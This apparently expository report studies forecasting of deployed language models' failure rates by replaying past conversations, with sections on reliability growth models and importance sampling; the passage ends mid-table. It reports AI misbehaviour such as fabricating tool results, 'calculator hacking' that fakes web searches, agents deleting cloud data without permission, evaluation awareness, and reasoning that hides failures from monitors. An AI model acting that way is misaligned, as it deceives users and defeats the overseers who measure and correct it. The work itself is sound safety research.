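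## Can replayed conversations predict failure rates before release?

Before releasing a new model, a developer has no record of how people will use it, but usually has millions of conversations with the model it replaces. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI uses these conversations to forecast failure rates. Their method, Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations with the old model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the replies that a judge flags as failures. After release, OpenAI can count the flags on the new model's real replies to see how far off the forecast was.

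### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
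4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on a sample of the new model's real replies and compare.

Williams and colleagues use the term "prefix" for the part of the conversation they keep. Each reply to a prefix counts as one demand, and each kind of prefix appears in the test about as often as it does in use. Deployment Simulation is therefore a form of acceptance testing, with an operational profile taken directly from the logs. An older OpenAI test, Challenging Prompts, also uses real prompts, but only ones that led earlier models to misbehave, so it is closer to fault-finding testing.

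P_old(h) is the frequency of prefix h in conversations with the old model, P_new(h) is its frequency after the release, and q(h) is the chance that the judge flags the new model's reply to h. The forecast estimates Σ P_old(h) q(h), while the rate after release is Σ P_new(h) q(h). The forecast can be wrong if the mix of conversations changes, or if the test environment differs from the real service in a way that changes q(h).

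The old model wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix, so the test can't detect failures that build up over several of the new model's own replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found that this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. The forecasts also count failed replies rather than failed conversations.

### Four releases, 20 categories

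The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use through other companies' products, so the forecasts describe only part of the models' use.

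Of the 20 categories of failure, 11 concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each category.

Because the same judge labelled the replies before and after release, the comparison shows how well the method predicts the rate of flags. It doesn't show how many of the flags were correct, because the judge can make the same mistakes in both counts.

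The method's simplest use is to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates of successive models in the nine categories that Challenging Prompts also covers. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

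Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, which the team fixed before seeing the results. The other nine are retrospective. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where that test found no failures in either model and so predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

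Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flags per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast off by a factor of |
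|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The correlation is high mostly because common failures stay common and rare ones stay rare. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation between the forecasts and the real rates is 0.88, based on the published figures. Reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 with either method. The simulation did much better than the old rates on lying about tools, which more than tripled between the two models. It did much worse on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving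 as if it had searched for something.

An ordinary confidence bound would not have given enough warning of these errors. If the GPT-5.4 forecast used about 200,000 prefixes, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, then its figure for calculator hacking was based on about three flagged replies. The 95% upper bound would be 3.9 per 100,000, and the real rate was nine times higher. By the same calculation, the real rate exceeded the upper bound in nine of the 20 categories, though only narrowly in two of them. A valid 95% bound should fail in about one category out of 20. The binomial bound accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

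### The registered tests

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and statistical tests publicly in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. One test compared Deployment Simulation with reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and another compared it with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. For a forecast rate r, and K flags among N real replies, each category's score was

−[K ln r + (N − K) ln(1 − r)] / N

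Lower scores are better. The team averaged the difference in scores between the two methods across the categories. To test whether chance could explain this average, they recalculated it for every possible way of reversing the signs of the categories' differences, which gives about a million combinations for 20 categories. The p-value is the proportion of combinations whose average favours Deployment Simulation at least as strongly as the real one.

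After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. During the analysis, the team found two mistakes in the comparison data. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like poor predictors.

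| Version of the analysis | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The main test gave no evidence that the simulation's forecasts beat the previous model's rates overall (p = 0.66). The other final p-value is below the usual 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

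The scoring rule partly explains why the simulation did worse overall. The rule gives much more weight to common failures than to rare ones, and without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. But the same rule let the category of lying about tools greatly improve the simulation's average, so excluding only fabricated facts would be unfair.

The paper also points out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rates in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because the previous rates there are by definition wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much. Still, developers most need to know about large increases, and reusing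 old rates can never predict one.

OpenAI used the first forecasts in roughly this way. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, describes them mainly as a check for worrying increases, which would have led to further investigation. Unlike an acceptance rule such as Zhao's, it doesn't set a limit that the rates had to meet. The card's forecast was 46.6 harassing replies per 100,000. The more realistic simulation later lowered this to 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

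### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues could replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them separate the two sources of error. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

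The first factor on the right is the error from the changed mix of conversations, because both simulations use the same model and test environment. The second is the error from the environment, because the model and the mix are the same. These errors can cancel, so the forecast looks perfect if the old mix doubles the estimate and the environment halves it.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software used to generate the replies and the live service's software, which OpenAI has since fixed. The mix of conversations may be harder to deal with. Failure rates also varied from week to week within a single release, so the researchers suggest drawing prefixes from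 the most recent conversations.

A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself. The developer can then use the result to correct the forecast, by multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change between the two models. In the nine categories with published figures, this correction clearly helps in four, makes the forecast worse in three and hardly matters in two. For harassment, it would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual 63.4.

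OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The card also reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This result is less reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation missed 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

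OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because the simulation had changed too much. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these reports with both a blind forecast and a published result. Changes in method can also produce large differences between forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassment flags per 100,000 replies, and the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6. But the later card reports no significant change in harassment when OpenAI ran both models through the same simulation. Most of the apparent fall must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI selected, generated or judged the replies.

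### Finding failures that nobody has listed

A forecast covers only the failures on the list, so the third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. The team calculated that rate from three assumptions. The audit would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample, there would be at most ten new kinds, and the overall chance of missing one should be no more than 5%. Splitting the 5% equally among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. For a kind that occurs in a share θ of N replies, the condition is

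P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

The number of cases approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. If the mean is 20, there is a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than ten cases. With N at about 700,000, a mean of 20 corresponds to a θ of 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which agrees with the prediction. But in a service that writes 100 million replies a day, a failure just below the threshold would still happen almost 2,900 times daily. The 700,000 conversations also date from after the release. A simulation with 200,000 prefixes has a higher threshold of 10 per 100,000 under the same assumptions, so a developer deciding whether to release the model would know less.

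Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit never misses a kind of failure with ten cases. Williams and colleagues retrospectively audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. But it was fairly common there, and it is the only new misalignment they know of in these releases.

The GPT-5.5 card gives some reason for doubt. It describes a test of the monitor that OpenAI uses for its coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases it had originally rated 3. But it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them, and human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4. If the ChatGPT audit noticed only half of the cases of a new failure and still had to notice ten, its threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

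### Does the model recognise the test?

A test with the right prompts can still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI reports that it has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Real conversations should contain fewer clues than invented ones. To check, Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays with the same model, and six groups of standard tests. They used three measures:

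| Measure | Real use | Replays | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| The model's written reasoning considers how someone will check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The separate copy identified tests mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

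The replays look far more like real use than the standard tests do. But a model might still be able to tell a replay from a real conversation even if the rates on these measures are similar, and the measures don't show how it would behave if it could. The comparison also leaves out Challenging Prompts, which come from real use too and probably contain few clues that they are tests, so it shows an advantage only over invented tests.

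The two measures of written reasoning were lower in the replays than in real use. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this may be because tool errors and other surprises, which can lead a model to mention a test, are less common in a replay without simulated tools. If so, the lower rates are another sign that the replay environment is imperfect.

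### Replaying coding agents

Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and websites, and the developer usually can't restore all of them to their earlier state. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

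OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call can get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which many commands can actually run
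- a database of tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

The team measured realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asking which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this improvement may be specific to GPT-5.4, since the team spent eight rounds improving the simulator against it. The GPT-5.6 card reports a rate of 42% with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge.

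A simulation can also fool such a judge yet give the wrong rate for a rare failure. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 and compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, the two agreed "just about, within error bars".

Estimates for serious misbehaviour have wide error bars. The GPT-5.5 card put the rate of severity-3 actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 runs would produce about 12 cases for each model, and a 50% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severity-3 actions than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although customers may use agents for quite different work than OpenAI's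 staff do. OpenAI has since used the method on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Judges of misaligned behaviour, in both chats and coding, also rely on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, the judge will miss more failures, so the number of flags may fall even if the number of failures doesn't. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability", which depends partly on how much its reasoning reveals, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

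### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Outside assessors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay the public WildChat conversations. Users agreed to have these published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting failure rate estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would have the higher failure rate, which is somewhat better than guessing.

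That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the study to five OpenAI models. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in replayed conversations at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations came from models that didn't do this. Forecasts with errors this large are useful for identifying which failures are common, but they can't support a tight bound.

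WildChat's predictions were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This figure can't refer to the same kind of error as their other averages, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6 times. It may refer to the absolute difference between rates, which tends to be larger for common failures. A separate score based on the likelihood of the observed counts was also significantly worse for the six categories, probably because WildChat contains few long tasks or tool calls. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

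Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full written reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, and nobody has published a comparison with another company's private data, so we don't know whether it works as well for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order was almost the same as in tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. However, such a ranking doesn't give failure rates in use, and the judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour models trained under similar policies.

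### Failures too rare to replay

Even with private data, the number of replays limits what a developer can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and by the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million to be 95% sure of seeing it. Sampling failure-prone cases more often could reduce that number, but not for failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations may never trigger them.

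## Do reliability growth models fit language models?

Developers usually try to remove the cause of a failure once they find it, so a service's failure rate should fall as use and repairs accumulate. A reliability growth model describes this decline statistically. Engineers fit the model to the times of past failures, then use the fitted curve to estimate the current failure rate and forecast later ones. This is tempting for rare failures because the forecasts can include rates far lower than any practical test could measure.

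### Four models of improvement

The Jelinski–Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. After i − 1 repairs, the failure rate is

φ(N − i + 1)

so every repair lowers the rate by the same amount. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, lists the model's other assumptions: faults act independently, repairs introduce no new faults, and the program runs in testing as it does in production.

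The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, replaces the fixed number of faults with an expected number, a, and lets the failure rate fall smoothly. If testing exposes each remaining fault at rate b, the expected number of faults found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

and the failure rate is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt). Suppose that a program has 100 expected faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per unit of testing. After 100 units, testers should have found 100 × (1 − e⁻²), or about 86 faults. About 14 remain, and the failure rate has dropped from 2 per unit to 0.27.

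Musa and Okumoto's model, from 1984, sets no limit on the number of faults. It assumes that early repairs remove the most frequent failures and later ones remove rarer failures, so each repair helps less than the one before. If λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ controls how quickly it falls, the expected number of failures by time t and the failure rate at that time are

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

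λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

With λ₀ = 2 and θ = 0.0173, this model, like Goel–Okumoto, starts at 2 failures per unit and predicts about 86 failures in the first 100 units. But its failure rate after 100 units is 0.45 per unit, compared with 0.27 for Goel–Okumoto, and it predicts 33 failures in the next 100 units, compared with 12.

The Littlewood–Verrall model (1973) allows for repairs that make a program worse. The failure rate before the i-th failure is a random draw from a Gamma distribution with mean α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) normally increases with i. The rate therefore tends to fall, but no single repair is certain to help. For example, with α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10i, the mean rate halves between the tenth and twentieth failures, but the repair after the tenth failure has a 46% chance of raising the rate.

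### Accuracy on real software

In 1986, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood compared the predictions of competing growth models on failure records from real projects. The models could give very different predictions from the same data, and none was best on every project. The researchers recommended checking each model's past predictions against the failures that followed, and choosing the one with the best record on the program in question. This works when failures are frequent enough to provide many checks, but it can't confirm a forecast of one failure in a million uses until the program has been used millions of times.

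Growth testing also has diminishing returns. In one of Musa's projects, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was about 290 seconds after 40 failures, and the test had run for 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to about 1,050 seconds, but the test had run for 70 times that long. By the rule of three, a finished program that does not fail during the test needs a test only three times as long as the average time to failure it has to demonstrate.

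*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard for airborne software, which gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence.

### A worst-case bound

In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield found a way to bound the failure rate without choosing a curve. Suppose that a fault causes failures at rate φ and that developers remove it at its first failure. The chance that it survives T units of use is e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that is φe^(−φT). A frequent fault has probably gone by then, and a very rare one contributes little. The contribution is largest when φ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. For N faults, therefore,

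expected failure rate ≤ N/(eT)

whatever the rates of the individual faults. The table compares this bound with the two curves from the earlier example.

| Units of testing | Goel–Okumoto rate | Musa–Okumoto rate | Worst-case bound for 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.037 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000004 | 0.056 | 0.037 |

The Musa–Okumoto rates exceed the bound because that model has no limit on the number of faults. By 1,000 units, the two growth models' rates differ by a factor of more than 10 million, although the models agreed on the number of failures in the first 100 units. Goel–Okumoto's rate is tiny because the model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Adams's IBM data contradict that assumption, because some faults caused failures thousands of times as often as others.

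The worst-case bound assumes that somebody notices every failure and removes its cause at once. Under that assumption, if a chat service with 100 million conversations a day starts with N = 1,000 faults, the bound after T = 30 days is about 12 failures a day. If only a share d of failures leads to a repair, the bound becomes N/(edT), or about 12,000 failures a day for a developer who learns of one failure in 1,000. The developer also needs a value for N. Engineers can estimate it for conventional programs from the size of the code and the number of faults in similar programs, but no established equivalent exists for a language model's weights.

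### Faults and repairs in a language model

In a conventional program, developers can define a fault by the change that fixes it. Retraining a language model can change billions of weights at once, and the same weights contribute to both good and bad answers, so the change doesn't isolate a fault. A developer can instead count kinds of failure, such as calculator hacking (the fake web searches described in the previous section). But retraining can make a kind of failure rarer without eliminating it, whereas a fault in the Jelinski–Moranda model is either present or gone.

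The software around the model does have ordinary, countable faults, and growth models could suit them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported on GitHub. Crashes made up 61%. The software or hardware environment was the cause in 46% of cases, and the user's configuration in 25%. But people probably report crashes to a bug tracker much more readily than bad answers, so these percentages don't show how failures in ordinary use divide between the model and its surroundings.

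Repairs and updates can also introduce new faults. Suppose updates add ν faults per unit of use, and each fault causes failures at rate b until its first failure leads to a repair. The number of faults then settles at ν/b and the failure rate at ν. In the worked example, adding half a fault per unit would leave a failure rate of 0.70 after 100 units instead of 0.27, and the rate would never fall below 0.5. Monitoring users' conversations more closely wouldn't lower this minimum, because every new fault causes one failure before anyone removes it. The minimum would fall only if updates added fewer faults or developers caught more of them before release.

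*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) raises this objection to growth models in computer security, where new releases and configuration changes keep adding vulnerabilities, and its own model includes these additions. Yim makes a similar argument about frequently updated services, using seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. He found that one-parameter distributions generally fitted the outages poorly and concluded that growth models are too simple for such services. This evidence is weaker than his argument, because he didn't fit the Goel–Okumoto model, which has two parameters. A uniform distribution, which would mean a steady outage rate, also passed his test on weekly and monthly data. In the last two years, an average of recent months predicted the next month's outages better than a large forecasting model did. This is roughly what we would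 expect if updates were adding faults about as fast as engineers removed them.

Growth models also need a stable operational profile. If people stop asking an assistant for legal advice because it often gets the law wrong, failures will fall without any repair to the model. Failures may also rise after an improvement if the better model attracts harder work, even though it would have done better than the old model on the old work.

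Exposure has to be comparable too. Counting failures per conversation corrects for changes in traffic, but not for conversations getting longer or the judge catching more failures.

### Four releases of GPT-5

OpenAI's production data offer a rare chance to see whether failure rates fall from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues published rates for nine categories of disallowed content in four successive models. The table gives raw rates, in flags per 100,000 replies, so two of the GPT-5.2 figures differ by 0.1 from those in the previous section.

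| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
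| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Only the rates for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell at every step, which is the pattern a growth model predicts. The fall in self-harm is small and involves few flags, so it could be due to chance. Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, and the total rose from about 195 flags per 100,000 replies to 274. The rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled, so a curve that can only fall will not fit it well.

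This doesn't prove that the models became less safe. The users, their requests and the safeguards all changed between releases, and OpenAI updated system prompts while a model was in service. A developer may also accept more flags to reduce needless refusals.

For its forecasts, OpenAI used replays that give two models the same conversations. On conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, GPT-5.2 received 14.3 hate flags per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 received 25.1, so changes in what users asked can't explain the whole rise.

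A new model can also fail in a new way, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. An engineer who had fitted a growth model to GPT-5's failures would have had no data on calculator hacking.

### Where growth models may still help

A growth model can be useful even when nobody can count the faults, as with self-driving cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) stud
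ies disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the car's software, using data from four companies' tests on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. It models each car's rate of disengagements as a baseline that changes over time, multiplied by the miles the car drove. The model therefore adjusts for mileage and describes the trend without assuming a fixed number of faults.

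They compared Musa–Okumoto and two other standard growth curves with a more flexible one. The standard curves were compatible with the data for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, though the best one for Zoox reduced to a constant rate. None of the standard curves matched Pony AI's events well. All of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so its early rate was high and very uncertain.

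Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the same events by month. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but the fall was not distinguishable from zero once they allowed for the extra month-to-month variation in the counts. Zoox showed no improvement. Even the clear trends may partly reflect easier routes or drivers who intervened less often. Disengagements also don't include dangerous behaviour that the driver failed to notice.

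Reliability growth models have rarely been applied to language models, and nobody seems to have published one that was fitted to a deployed language model's failures and checked against later ones. Pan and colleagues argue that the same statistical tools would work for agents, with retraining or tighter controls as the repairs and task-hours or tool calls replacing miles as the measure of exposure. But they say the tools need field records that link failures to exposure and to the version in use, and that these records are missing.

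The closest example in their review is an image classifier that researchers attacked with distorted pictures and then retrained. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public data repository, presents a growth model that can include outside factors, such as the strength of an attack. The model still assumes a finite total number of failures.

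The assumptions would be more plausible for a language model whose weights stay frozen while developers patch its filters. Each patch closes an identifiable gap and can't change how the model itself answers unrelated prompts. Engineers could then plot newly discovered gaps against the number of conversations, if use stayed fairly stable and somebody checked whether the patches were blocking acceptable answers.

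Reliability growth models could also be applied to bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, with hours of searching as the exposure. Suppose participants find 40 distinct jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in the first 1,000 hours and ten more in the next 1,000. Goel–Okumoto fits these counts with a total of 53 jailbreaks, leaving about three to find. Musa–Okumoto fits them equally well but predicts six more in the next 1,000 hours, with no limit on the total. Both results describe how hard it is to find another jailbreak with current methods, not how likely the language model is to fail in ordinary use. A new attack technique or a better AI search tool could also suddenly make discovery much faster.

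### Carrying evidence to a new version

A developer may have no growth curve but still believe that a new version is better than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative Bayesian method for using the old version's record in this case.

If an assessor has confidence c that the old version meets a target and confidence w that the new version is no worse, their confidence that the new version meets the target should be at least c + w − 1, because both statements are true with at least that probability. The assessor must take the old version's record into account when choosing w, because a long run without failures makes that version harder to match.

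Suppose that, after 30 million conversations without failure, an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's failure probability is below one in 10 million. The new version's failure probability only has to be below one in a million, also with 95% confidence. The table uses the worst prior consistent with these beliefs, as in the conservative method described earlier.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further conversations without failure needed |
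|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.3 million |
| 75% | 2.3 million |
| 60% | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 3.5 million |

Testing the new version from scratch takes 3 million conversations, so the old evidence reduces the testing needed only if the assessor is more than about 60% confident that the new version is no worse. OpenAI's published rates don't justify much more confidence than that. The rate of flags fell in 13 of 27 comparisons between successive releases (48%). When OpenAI gave both models the same conversations, the newer model had the lower rate in 16 of the 27 (59%).

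An assessor could more easily defend the weaker belief that the new version fails at most twice as often as the old one, since the real rate no more than doubled in 21 of the 27 comparisons. With 78% confidence in that belief, the assessor would still need about 2.5 million new conversations, a saving of less than a fifth. Even that confidence depends on treating OpenAI's record in nine categories as a guide to other, much rarer failures.

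Direct evidence that an update changes very little can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Suppose a patch to a filter changes the response in one conversation in 1,000 and the rest of the service stays exactly the same. To show with 95% confidence that the patch adds no more than one failure in a million conversations, a tester needs to run only 3,000 of the affected conversations without a failure. This shortcut doesn't work for retraining, which can change the model's answer to any prompt.

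## Can rare failures be measured with fewer samples?

The filter patch in the last example takes few samples to test because the tester knows which conversations it can affect. Importance sampling uses less certain knowledge, about which cases are more likely to fail. The tester draws those cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Since 2024, researchers have adapted the method to language models, and some of their experiments estimate rates as low as one in a billion.

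### How the weights work

Let z stand for a whole trial, meaning a prompt together with the model's answer. P(z) is the probability of z in real use, V(z) is its probability in the test, and F(z) is 1 if the trial is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Then

p = Σ P(z) F(z) = Σ V(z) × [P(z)/V(z)] × F(z)

The second sum is an average over trials drawn from V, so a tester can estimate it by drawing n trials from V, adding up the weights w(z) = P(z)/V(z) of those that fail, and dividing by n. The estimate equals p on average, provided V can produce every failure that can happen in use.

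Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 conversations with a travel assistant concerns a flight across the International Date Line. The assistant gets the arrival date wrong in 1% of these and never fails otherwise, so p is 1 in 100,000. A tester takes half of 10,000 test conversations from this group. Each failure in the group gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The test should produce about 50 failures, which gives an estimate for p of 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Plain sampling would need 5 million conversations to be as precise.

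The variance formulas show where the saving comes from. Plain sampling has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With importance sampling it is

(w̄p − p²)/n

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that happen in real use. As long as w̄ is much larger than p, the number of samples needed falls by a factor of about 1/w̄, which is 500 in the example. The ideal V would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they occur. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but nobody can build that distribution without already knowing the answer. Practical methods look for an approximation to it.

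### When the test misses a kind of failure

Suppose the travel assistant also quotes a price in the wrong currency in one in 100,000 of the other conversations. The true p is now 2 in 100,000, and half of the failures have a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002. The same test of 10,000 conversations has two likely results:

| What the test finds | Chance | Estimate per 100,000 | Effective sample size |
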